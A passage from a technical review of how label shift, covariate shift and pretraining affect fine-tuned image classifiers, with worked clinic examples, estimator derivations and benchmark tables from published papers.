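- Office-Home shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. The samples held between 857 and 1,493 images from 30 classes.

After fine-tuning, they added a single number γ to the logits of all missing classes. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly when choosing among all classes. "Seen" classes are those in the fine-tuning sample.

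| Model | ImageNet-R/S, seen | ImageNet-R/S, missing | VTAB, seen | VTAB, missing | Office-Home, seen | Office-Home, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5 | 23.8 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 | 86.4 | 39.1 | 88.3 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuned, γ from average logit gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 85.3 | 48.2 | 87.7 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuned, γ from pretend-missing classes | 60.1 | 54.0 | 47.1 | 67.8 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
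| Fine-tuned, best γ on the test data | 73.6 | 47.6 | 75.6 | 62.8 | 79.1 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 82.9 |

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, fine-tuning cut accuracy on the missing classes from 23.8% to 3.5%. With the best γ, accuracy on those classes rose to 47.6%, twice that of the pretrained model. Since changing γ alone produced this gain, fine-tuning cannot have destroyed the features for those classes.

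Mai and colleagues also tested the features directly. They discarded the head and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features, computed from held-out images of every class. Fine-tuning raised this classifier's accuracy on the missing classes from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet variants, and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home. The full model's accuracy also held steady or improved when its predictions were restricted to the missing classes. Without that restriction, it assigned almost every image from those classes to a class in the fine-tuning sample.

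This happens because training on a sample with no images of a class only pushes that class's logit down. The weights of the missing classes all moved in nearly the same direction, so their logits fell together and stayed in the same order. The features could improve because an image's features change along with those of similar images in the sample. If clip art changes how similar objects look in similar ways, learning to recognize a clip-art mug also helps with a clip-art bottle. Mai and colleagues derive this for a two-layer linear network and call it a preliminary explanation.

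### When the wrong proportions do reach the features

Tu and colleagues had recommended freezing the old head during fine-tuning to preserve what it had learned about the missing classes. When Mai and colleagues tested this on Office-Home, nearest-average accuracy on those classes fell from 73.7% to 69.5%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised it. They suggest that training still pushes the model towards the classes in the sample, and with the head frozen, only the features can change. A label shift can therefore harm the features if the head is frozen and cannot adjust to the new proportions.

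Even with the best γ, the offset left overall accuracy 9 to 11 percentage points below that of a model fine-tuned on all the classes. This γ was chosen using the test data, which a practitioner would not have.

Mai and colleagues offer two ways to choose γ from the fine-tuning sample alone. One measures how far the logits of the missing classes are below those of the wrong classes that are in the sample. The other treats some of the sample's classes as missing and finds the offset that balances accuracy between those classes and the rest. Neither method was reliable on every dataset. On Office-Home, the first recovered only about half the lost accuracy. On VTAB, the second overcorrected so much that overall accuracy fell to 57.4%, below both the fine-tuned model without an offset (62.8%) and the pretrained model (58.3%).

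The features also improved less when the sample covered few classes, or when the missing classes were very different from the ones it included, such as trucks when the sample contained only animals. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which many practitioners use by default, did noticeable damage unless the learning rate and weight decay were small. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the result held over a wide range of settings.

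### Proportions inherited from pretraining

A model can also learn the wrong class proportions in pretraining. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, so it can be used on a new task without fine-tuning. But its pretraining data comes from the web, where some subjects appear far more often than others. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* sorts the ImageNet classes by their estimated frequency in that data and divides them into three equal groups. Without fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy was 78.0% on the most frequent group and 57.2% on the least frequent.

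Combining CLIP with a fine-tuned copy of itself, a common way to make fine-tuned models more robust, can preserve this bias. Averaging the two models' weights raised accuracy on the frequent classes by 1.7 percentage points and lowered it on the rare ones by 0.9. Generalized Logit Adjustment removes the bias before combining the models. It subtracts the log of the pretraining class proportions from the original model's logits and the log of the fine-tuning class proportions from the fine-tuned model's, then adds the two sets of logits.

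To estimate the pretraining proportions, the method's first version searched for those that gave the fewest errors on labelled examples of the new task. A later version, which works better with few examples, sets up an equation for them. Let P_ij be the average probability that the model gives to class i on examples of class j. If the model's probabilities are right and each class looks the same in both datasets, the vector q of pretraining proportions satisfies

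q = Pq

This holds because the model's average prediction over its own training data should equal the class proportions in those data.

In the medical test example, suppose a clinic receives a model from a place where 10% of patients were sick, but nobody recorded that figure. The model gives a 50% probability of disease after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one. On labelled patients at the new clinic, its average prediction is 45.1% for the sick and 6.1% for the healthy. The equation is then q = 0.451q + 0.061(1 − q), so q = 0.1, which matches the unrecorded 10%. This result does not depend on what proportion of the new clinic's patients are sick.

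With both corrections, accuracy rose by up to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, by 1.9 to 4.4 on average over 11 datasets with few examples per class, and by 2.4 on datasets with very uneven class sizes. These gains are much smaller than the 21-point gap between CLIP's accuracy on frequent and rare classes. Offsets probably explain only part of that gap, since a model that has seen few images of a class may also have learned worse features for it.

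### Estimating the new proportions without labels

Correcting the offsets for deployment requires the target proportions q(y), but a hospital may have thousands of recent scans and no diagnoses from which to calculate them. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of them. The true rate is probably even higher, because pneumonia was rare in the training data and the model therefore underestimates its probability in doubtful cases.

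Their method uses the model's known error rates to work back from its predictions to the true proportions. This works because, under label shift, the model makes the same mistakes on each class at the same rates as before. For the two clinics, the steps are as follows:

1. On labelled patients from the first clinic, measure how often each prediction goes with each true state. Half the patients are sick and the test is right 90% of the time, so 45% of patients are sick and test positive, 5% are sick and test negative, 5% are healthy and test positive, and 45% are healthy and test negative. These four numbers form the confusion matrix C.
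2. Run the test on unlabelled patients at the second clinic and count the results. The test is positive for 18% and negative for 82%.
3. Find the ratios w = q(y)/p(y) that would produce these counts. The equations are 0.45 w(sick) + 0.05 w(healthy) = 0.18 and 0.05 w(sick) + 0.45 w(healthy) = 0.82, and the solution is w(sick) = 0.2 and w(healthy) = 1.8.
4. Multiply by the old proportions. The estimated prevalence is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, which is correct.

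The ratios can then correct the offsets. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the model on the source data, weighting each example by the ratio for its class. The ratios can be estimated even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated and its predictions are often wrong, as long as C is invertible. C is not invertible if the model cannot distinguish between two classes at all, because any split between them would then give the same counts.

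### Why small samples cause trouble

With two classes, the estimated prevalence is

(share of positive results − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For this test the denominator is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and dividing by it increases any chance error in the share of positive results by a quarter. With 100 unlabelled patients, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is 4.8 percentage points, which is large when the true prevalence is 10%. If only 8 of the 100 test positive, the estimated prevalence is negative. For a test with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the denominator is 0.2 and the standard error is 25 percentage points, which makes the estimate useless.

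In practice, the error rates also come from a finite sample. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of w. The bound shrinks as both samples grow and is inversely proportional to σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. A weak classifier or a rare class makes σ small. The bound applies only when the number n of labelled source examples exceeds 80 log n / σ², which is about 2,500 examples even for a perfect classifier with two equally common classes. The estimate may work well with fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

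Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point out that with few examples the measured C can come close to having no inverse, and the estimated ratios can then be arbitrarily wrong. They estimate θ = w − 1, the departure from no shift, and add a penalty on its size. They then use only a fraction λ of the estimate:

ŵ = 1 + λθ̂

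In the clinic example, θ is −0.8 for the sick and 0.8 for the healthy. With λ = 0.5, the ratios would be 0.6 and 1.4, equivalent to assuming a prevalence of 30%, halfway between the old figure of 50% and the estimate of 10%. This adds some bias but reduces random error.

They also give a rough rule for when to trust the estimate fully. For ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier, 1,000 source examples and a shift that doubles the share of one class, the rule requires about 190 unlabelled target examples. Below that number, the rule is to ignore the estimate. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, using only part of the estimate when there were few target examples improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full correction and no correction.

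A simpler option when fine-tuning is to count the labels in the target sample, provided that its examples were drawn at random. With 100 labelled patients, the standard error of an estimated 10% prevalence is 3.0 points. Matching that precision with the 90% test takes about 256 unlabelled patients. Unlabelled patients usually cost much less, so the indirect estimate can still be worth having.

### Newer estimators

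Another method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the predicted probabilities instead of counting predictions. It corrects each probability for the current estimate of the proportions, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats. At the second clinic, the estimated prevalence starts at 50%, falls to 24%, 16% and then 13%, and eventually settles at 10%.

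*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that earlier comparisons found this method more accurate than the confusion-matrix method if the user first calibrates the model. But it needs the probability of every class to be right. The paper's own method first counts the classes among the model's most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the running count, and adds the resulting class to the count. This method needs only the top class to be right after each correction.

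Their method consistently beat the older one on MNIST and CIFAR-10, across different kinds of calibration and degrees of shift. But it assumes that most predictions are confident and that almost all the confident ones are correct. A classifier fine-tuned on 50 difficult medical images may not meet these assumptions.

None of these methods allows for a class missing from the source. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) estimates the proportions, with confidence intervals, when the target includes one new class. In its simulations with 1,200 target observations, a fifth of them from the new class, an earlier method called PULSE gave an estimate of one known class's share that was off by about 12.5% of the true value. The new method had much less bias.

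### When the classes also look different

All these estimates can be wrong if P(X|Y) changes. If the second infection lowers the test's specificity to about 77%, as in the earlier example, the share of positive results rises to 30%. The confusion-matrix method still assumes a specificity of 90%, so it estimates a prevalence of 25% when the true figure is 10%, and no one could detect the error from the unlabelled data alone.

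Real changes in prevalence often come with other changes. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of positive tests changed at the same time as treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus. They built a benchmark from 14 datasets of images, text and tables in which the look of each class varies naturally, for instance between hospitals or between photographs and sketches. They then varied the target's class proportions to different degrees, producing 560 source-target pairs.

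They tested 13 methods of unsupervised domain adaptation on these pairs. Such methods learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. When the proportions changed little or not at all, the methods often did better than a model trained only on the source. Under the most severe changes, nearly all the popular methods did worse than the source-only model, as did several methods designed specifically for changing proportions.

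Two simple corrections removed most of the harm. During training, Garg and colleagues balanced the classes in both the source and target data, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target data. Afterwards, they estimated the target proportions and adjusted the final classifier to match. This often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the proportions had changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point on average when the proportions had not changed. The estimators were useful even though their main assumption was false, at least for the moderate changes in appearance in these datasets. For text, the best approach overall was to skip adaptation and only adjust the source-trained model to match the estimated target proportions.

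### A limit on matching the features

Many of the methods that failed try to give the features the same distribution in the source and the target. The hope is that a head trained on source features will then work on target features too. Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this must cause errors when the class proportions differ. Let ε_S and ε_T be the error rates on the source and the target. Then

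ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d(labels) − d(features))²

whenever d(labels) is the larger of the two distances. Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the proportions differ, making the features more alike raises the lower limit on the total error.

In the two-clinic example, perfectly matching the feature distributions would make any head predict disease for the same share of patients at both clinics. Because 50% of patients are sick at one clinic and 10% at the other, the head's error rates at the two clinics would add up to at least 40 percentage points. The test they already have is wrong for 10% of patients at each clinic, a total of 20 points, so perfect matching would at least double that total.

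The theorem gives a much lower limit in this case, about 7 points, and Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. The theorem also doesn't guarantee success when the proportions are equal, and they describe such a case in which the features match perfectly but the two error rates still add up to 100%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) emphasizes that the bound does not depend on the algorithm. It says that methods that match features while minimizing source error are fundamentally flawed when the proportions differ.

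Ordinary fine-tuning does not have this problem, because it minimizes the error on labelled target examples without forcing the target features to follow the source distribution. When the features differ between the datasets by as much as the labels do, the lower limit falls to zero. The theorem is therefore evidence that label shift harms one family of adaptation methods, but it does not measure how much label shift harms a fine-tuned model.

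### A few labels instead of many unlabelled examples

If unsupervised methods are so sensitive to the proportions, using a few labels might work better. *Few-shot Fine-tuning is All You Need for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2023) compared six unsupervised methods with fine-tuning on a few labelled images per class. Both approaches started from models trained on a source dataset with the same classes as the target. The unsupervised methods used 80% of the target images, without labels.

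In the first three datasets in the table, the class proportions differ naturally between domains. The number in brackets is the Bhattacharyya distance between the proportions, which is 0 when they are equal and would be 0.11 for the two clinics. In the last two datasets, the source has a few common classes and many rare ones, and the target reverses their order of frequency. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

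| | Office31 (0.02) | VLCS (0.10) | Terra (0.31) | Office-Home, reversed | VisDA, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.6 | 56.7 | 29.2 | – | – |
| Best of six unsupervised methods | 90.2 | 71.3 | 31.0 | 63.1 | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 label per class | 82.9 | 64.4 | 39.2 | 61.6 | – |
| Fine-tuning, 3 labels per class | 87.6 | 71.5 | 48.4 | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| Probing then fine-tuning, 3 labels per class | 88.9 | 73.0 | 49.0 | 72.0 | 75.6 |

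On Terra, a set of camera-trap photographs with the largest natural label shift, five of the six unsupervised methods made the model worse. Fine-tuning on one labeled image per class beat all six by at least 8 percentage points. On the reversed version of Office-Home, fine-tuning on one labeled image per class roughly matched the best unsupervised method, and using three clearly beat it. Where the proportions were nearly equal, as in Office31, the unsupervised methods still beat fine-tuning on three labeled images per class.

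The camera traps also differ in background and lighting, so label shift may not explain the whole result on Terra. The reversed datasets are better evidence of its effect, because they are the original datasets with some images removed.

These results depend on starting with a model already trained to recognize the classes. On ordinary Office-Home with one label per class, full fine-tuning of such a model reached 64.5%, compared with 62.3% for training only the head. With a model pretrained on ImageNet, full fine-tuning reached 31.7%, compared with 42.6% for training only the head. When the classes were new to the model, one image per class was too little data to update the whole network safely.

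By contrast, in the earlier paper *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020), an unsupervised method beat full fine-tuning of a ResNet-18 with fewer than about 1,000 labelled target examples, and beat fine-tuning of the last layer with fewer than about 4,000. The two papers used different shifts and training procedures, so a few labels will not always be enough to beat an unsupervised method.

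Lee, Seo and colleagues also made label shift easier for fine-tuning than it would be in practice. They trained on the same number of images from each class and used one more labelled image per class to choose the learning rate. For every dataset in the table except Office31, they averaged accuracy over classes, so the test weighted rare and common classes equally, just as the training set did. Someone with a new camera trap would first have to find an image of each species. If a species appears in 2% of the photographs, they would have to label 50 random photographs on average to find the first one.

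## What happens when only the inputs change?

The camera-trap photographs differed in background and lighting as well as in their mix of species. A new background doesn't change which species is in the photograph, so a change in background alone would be a covariate shift. Covariate shift harms a model only if the model approximates the true rule poorly on the target inputs, however well it does so on the source data.

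### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true rule is y = x² and the source inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1. The straight line with the smallest mean squared error on these inputs is

y = x − 1/6

The slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both equal 1/12, so the slope is 1, and the line passes through the averages x = 1/2 and y = 1/3. The line's typical error is 0.07 within the source range, but at x = 2 it predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4.

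More source data would not help, because this line is already the best fit to the source. If the target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line for them is y = 3x − 13/6, which predicts 3.83 at x = 2. A few labelled target examples from that range are enough to get close to it.

Fitting a quadratic curve to noise-free source data would have recovered y = x² exactly. Statisticians call a model well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true rule. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems with well-specified models, ordinary fitting to the source data is the best possible method up to a constant factor.

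The line is misspecified, and the usual remedy is importance weighting. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces the method to Shimodaira's 2000 paper. It multiplies each source example's error by q(x)/p(x), the target density divided by the source density, so inputs that are more common in the target than in the source count for more. If the target inputs lay between 0.5 and 1, weighting would discard the lower half of the source data and improve the prediction at x = 1 from 0.83 to 0.96. For target inputs between 1 and 2, there are no source examples to weight.

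Even a well-specified model can need far more source data under covariate shift. With 100 source examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the fitted quadratic has a standard error of about 0.02 within the source range and 0.30 at x = 2. Reducing the error at x = 2 to the level within the source range would take about 290 times as many source examples.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning a linear model

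Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, work out how much source data can replace target data in a well-specified model. The model predicts y as w · x, and the true weights w* are the same in source and target. Training starts from w = 0 and uses stochastic gradient descent, which takes one example at a time and moves the weights a small step γ to reduce the error on it:

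w ← w + γ (y − w · x) x

The procedure goes once through M source examples and then once through N target examples. The step size halves at intervals within each phase.

Two matrices describe the shift. The source covariance G measures how much the source inputs vary in each direction, where a direction is a weighted combination of inputs, such as the overall brightness of an image. The target covariance H measures the same for the target inputs. G determines how quickly pretraining learns the weight for a direction, and H determines how much any remaining error in that weight increases the loss on the target.

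Without noise and with a constant step size γ, training on M source examples leaves a fraction (1 − γμ)^M of the initial error in a direction where the source inputs have variance μ. With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, almost none of the error remains in a direction with μ = 1, but about 90% remains in one with μ = 0.001. If the target inputs vary a lot in the second direction, the pretrained model will do badly on them.

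Wu and colleagues prove that about N² source examples can match N target examples for a broad class of problems. To match 100 target examples, pretraining would need on the order of 10,000 source examples. The full condition is

M ≥ N² × 4r / (αD)

where M and N are each divided by their own logarithm. Here r is the largest ratio of target variance to source variance among the directions that N target examples could teach, D is roughly the number of those directions, and α is a constant, equal to 3 for normally distributed inputs. The theorem also assumes that G and H have the same principal directions and that the noise is not too small relative to the signal. If the source hardly varies in a direction that matters to the target, r is huge and the N² rule no longer holds.

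Fine-tuning relaxes this condition. A few target examples quickly teach the directions in which the target varies most, so r no longer has to cover them. Wu and colleagues give an example with two directions that matter. One is strong in the target and almost absent from the source. The other is strong in the source, but in the target it is one of many equally weak directions. To bring the target error below a small number ε, each kind of training needs the following numbers of examples, up to constant factors:

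| Training | Source examples | Target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | none | at least ε^−1.5 |
| Source only | at least ε^−2 | none |
| Source, then target | ε^−1 log(1/ε) | ε^−1 log²(1/ε) |

The combination works better because each dataset gives good information about the direction that the other covers poorly. But the logarithms matter at realistic sample sizes. If all the constants were 1, fine-tuning would need fewer target examples than target-only training only when ε is below about 0.0002, and target-only training already needs about 400,000 examples at that point. The example proves that large savings are possible at very high precision, but those savings appear only at sample sizes far larger than 200 X-rays.

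Wu and colleagues' simulations use smaller samples and inputs with 200 dimensions. They reversed the order of the k largest source variances, so the direction with the most variance in the target had k² times less variance in the source. With k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on target data. With k = 10, it fell clearly short, but a small amount of fine-tuning closed the gap. With k = 20, the change in inputs alone removed almost all the benefit of pretraining, and a model pretrained on 5,000 source examples needed nearly as many target examples as one trained from scratch.

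Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, find the lowest worst-case error that any method can reach from labelled source data, for any pair of source and target input covariances. The optimal method applies a linear transformation to the best source estimate, which adds some bias but reduces random error. Computing the transformation requires the target covariance, which can be estimated from unlabelled target inputs. Stochastic gradient descent doesn't use this information but is still close to optimal for many shifts. Liu and colleagues also describe cases where the error falls slowly until the source sample reaches a critical size, then drops rapidly. Someone who stopped collecting data before that point could wrongly conclude that more would not help.

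Both papers concern linear models with fixed inputs, so they describe a head on frozen features better than a network whose features change.

### How many target examples is a source example worth?

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, study classifiers and summarize the shift in one number, the transfer exponent ρ. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best classifier of the same kind. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which every classifier of that kind satisfies

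target excess error ≤ (C × source excess error)^(1/ρ)

for some moderate constant C. With C = 1 and a source excess error of 1%, the target excess error is at most 1% if ρ = 1, but it can reach 10% if ρ = 2.

Suppose a medical test calls a patient sick when a reading exceeds a cut-off, and the estimated cut-off is slightly too high. The test then misclassifies only the patients whose readings fall between the true cut-off and the estimated one. If readings are spread evenly in the target but thin out towards the true cut-off in the source, few source patients fall in that gap, so the error is hard to detect from source data and the exponent is above 1. Swapping source and target lowers the exponent to 1, because evenly spread readings cover the gap well. The exponent can even be below 1 if the source has unusually many readings near the cut-off, which makes source examples more useful than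 target ones.

Source and target inputs don't have to overlap for transfer to work. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of points on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, where a plane through the centre separates the classes. A plane that works for one sphere works equally well for the other, so ρ = 1. By contrast, the line fitted to y = x² failed outside the range of its training data because fitting that data didn't make its slope match the curve's elsewhere.

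If the labels contain no noise, the best guaranteed target error from M source and N target examples is the smaller of (d/M)^(1/ρ) and d/N, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifier is and equals the number of weights in a linear classifier. The table applies this formula to a classifier with ten weights, with all constants set to 1.

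| Transfer exponent | Target examples that a million source examples can replace | Source examples needed to replace 1,000 target examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 22,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 460 | 10,000,000 |

With an exponent of 2, it is worth paying up to 100 times as much for a target label as for a source label. But a practitioner who downloads a pretrained model pays almost nothing for the source data. Even with an exponent of 3, a million source examples would be worth more than 200 target labels.

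Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe a procedure for buying labels that doesn't require an estimate of the exponent. It buys increasingly large batches of source and target labels and stops when either dataset guarantees the required error. It tests the source data by measuring how much the classifiers that fit them well still disagree on unlabelled target inputs. The total cost is close to the minimum.

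The formula takes the smaller of two errors, so using both datasets improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor over using the better one alone. In Wu and colleagues' example, however, the combination needed far fewer examples than either dataset alone. The two results are compatible because Hanneke and Kpotufe's guarantee covers the worst problem with a given exponent, while Wu and colleagues analyse each problem separately. In a particular problem, each dataset may provide information the other lacks.

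### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

Some methods assume only that similar inputs have similar outcomes, so they can learn only from source examples close to the target inputs. In *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning*, Kpotufe defines a related exponent for these methods, based on how much source data lies around each target input. This exponent can equal the difference in dimension between the source and target inputs. Inputs have a lower dimension when they vary in fewer ways, as one person's handwriting does compared with a large collection of images.

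Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, analyse this case for numerical outcomes. The source inputs fill a space of D dimensions, while the target inputs lie within a distance δ of a smooth d-dimensional surface, or manifold. The smoothness β is roughly the number of derivatives the true function has. The M source and N target examples are together worth

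n = M^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) + N

target examples. The best achievable squared error depends on whether δ is above or below a threshold of about n^(−1/(2β+d)):

- Below the threshold, the error is about n^(−2β/(2β+d)), the same as if the target inputs lay exactly on the surface.
- Above the threshold, it is about (M + N δ^(d−D))^(−2β/(2β+D)), which depends on δ and gets worse as the inputs move away from the surface.

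The formula changes at the threshold, but the error does not jump. If D = 10, d = 2 and β = 2, a million source examples are as useful as about 370 target examples. Adding them to a target sample of 100 lowers the squared error from about 0.046 to 0.017, if the constants are 1. The threshold is then about 0.36, on inputs that range from −1 to 1, and it shrinks as the samples grow. With little data, the target inputs can therefore lie some distance from the surface without making the problem harder.

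The ratio of a million to 370 applies to methods that learn only from nearby examples. A pretrained network may do much better if its features place distant inputs close together, as the plane did for the two spheres.

### Fine-tuning on few images and testing on shifted ones

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured the deployment gap for real networks. They trained on a limited number of images and tested on shifted images of the same classes, without using any labels from the shifted data. They used three datasets:

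- ImageNet, with 1, 5 or about 13 training images for each of 1,000 classes. The five test sets include sketches, paintings and objects seen from unusual angles.
- iWildCam, with 1,370 to 25,931 camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species. The test photographs come from other cameras.
- Camelyon, with 3,000 to 30,000 images of tissue with or without a tumour. The test images come from another hospital.

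Camelyon comes closest to a pure covariate shift, because tumours are about equally common in all its parts. In iWildCam, by contrast, the mix of species can vary between cameras.

The table gives accuracy on the shifted images for vision transformers of one size, averaged over the three sample sizes. Singh and colleagues froze each network and trained a new classifier on its features, except in the first row. MSN and DINO are self-supervised models pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

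| Pretrained model | ImageNet variants | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text descriptions only | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |
| CLIP | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| Labelled ImageNet-21k (a larger ImageNet) | – | 16.9 | 81.1 |
| Labelled ImageNet | – | 18.6 | 83.2 |
| MSN | 22.8 | 19.7 | 78.8 |
| DINO | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |

No model was the most robust on every dataset. CLIP was far ahead on the ImageNet variants when it used only text descriptions of the classes, but training a new classifier on a few images halved its accuracy. On Camelyon, CLIP's accuracy with text descriptions was close to chance, and DINO did best. The top four models on iWildCam were within about one point of each other, so their order means little.

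Singh and colleagues then tested methods designed to improve robustness, including probing before fine-tuning. Another method, called a model soup, averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. The next table gives the change in accuracy at the new Camelyon hospital, in percentage points, compared with MSN without these methods.

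| Method | 3,000 images | 15,000 images | 30,000 images | All 302,436 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, probing then fine-tuning | +2 | −3 | +1 | +7 |
| MSN, model soup | +3 | −2 | +3 | +12 |
| CLIP, probing then fine-tuning | +8 | −3 | −6 | +11 |
| CLIP, model soup | +10 | −1 | +5 | +10 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | −5 | +8 | +11 | +14 |

Every method improved results on the full dataset but worsened them for at least one smaller size. The irregular pattern suggests that chance plays a part, and Singh and colleagues repeated only some of the experiments, with two runs each. The baseline also changed, from a frozen network for the small samples to a fully fine-tuned one for the full dataset.

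They name WiSE-FT with CLIP as the main exception and say it improved robustness at every sample size. Their detailed results for Camelyon don't quite support this, as they include the 5-point loss with 3,000 images. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, but on Camelyon they chose the setting that leaves out the original model, so those results are for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP. An equal average reached only 60% on the small samples, compared with 88% without averaging. On iWildCam, where they did use an equal average, WiSE-FT gained 8 to 12 points with small samples and 5 with all the data.

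A method that fails on a full dataset can also help on a small one. On iWildCam, probing and then fine-tuning CLIP gained 6 points with 1,370 images but lost 6 with the full dataset. Results on large samples, good or bad, are therefore a poor guide to results on small ones.

Singh and colleagues did not train a network from scratch for comparison. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports results for one trained on iWildCam. After 300 passes through the data, the network classified 93% of its training images correctly. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 29% on new images from the training cameras and about 10% on images from new cameras. The score for new cameras had stopped improving after about 100 passes, so longer training would not have closed the gap.

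### What has changed with newer models

Newer pretrained models are much more accurate on shifted everyday images, but the best choice depends on the shift. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 91.1% accuracy on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 81.1% for its predecessor, DINOv2. SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned images, did slightly better on renditions and sketches (92.2% and 71.8%, against 91.1% and 71.3% for DINOv3), while DINOv3 was clearly better on corrupted images. These classifiers were trained on the full ImageNet dataset, so the comparison does not show how the models perform with few labels.

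Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, tested CLIP and DINOv2 with 16 labelled images per ImageNet class. The shifted average in the table covers four variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-R.

| Model and method | ImageNet | Shifted average | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, detailed text descriptions only | 69.6 | 60.0 | 77.1 |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning | 72.3 | 59.3 | 75.3 |
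| CLIP, VEST | 75.4 | 64.2 | 81.0 |
| DINOv2, full fine-tuning | 77.0 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| DINOv2, VEST | 79.4 | 67.5 | 78.8 |

After full fine-tuning, DINOv2 scored almost 5 points higher than CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs but almost 4 points lower on average across the four shifted variants. Nearly all of that deficit came from ImageNet-R. On the other three variants, DINOv2 was either ahead or less than a point behind.

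Wang, Liu and Kong's own method, VEST, adds about 500 images per class from a public web collection, updates only some of the later layers, and uses further web images to decide when to stop training. For CLIP, choosing a better stopping point raised the shifted average from 59.3% to 60.9%, and updating only the last four blocks of layers raised it to 61.8%. The extra images and a second round of training brought it to 64.2%. Updating late layers is consistent with the earlier finding that tuning the first block works best for corrupted images, because in that case the labelled sample itself was corrupted.

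With VEST, DINOv2 overtook CLIP on the shifted average, so a ranking of pretrained models can reverse when the fine-tuning method changes. VEST also learned from web images, which gave it far more than 16 images per class.

Pretrained models still need to be adapted to specialized images. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which tested models that take both images and text, fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 4.6 to 91.1 on iWildCam and from 51.1 to 95.3 on Camelyon, but InstructBLIP reached only 12.1 on iWildCam. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) also found large gains from fine-tuning CLIP on iWildCam and on satellite images. In those tests, WiSE-FT worked best when the fine-tuned model had 80% to 90% of the weight, and it improved accuracy less on shifted data than on familiar data.

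Adapting a model to the wrong data can reduce its accuracy. *WildIng* (2026) trained models on other datasets and tested them on Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs. Without adaptation, CLIP correctly classified 39.1% of the images from one group of cameras. CLIP-Adapter, which adds a small trained module to the same model, correctly classified 27.5%.

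## What happens when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes?

Under covariate shift, enough source data can often replace target data, because the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both. Under conditional shift that relation differs, so even unlimited source data can only make the model's estimate of the source relation more precise. Fine-tuning then has to correct this estimate with the few labelled target examples available.

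### Where conditional shift comes from

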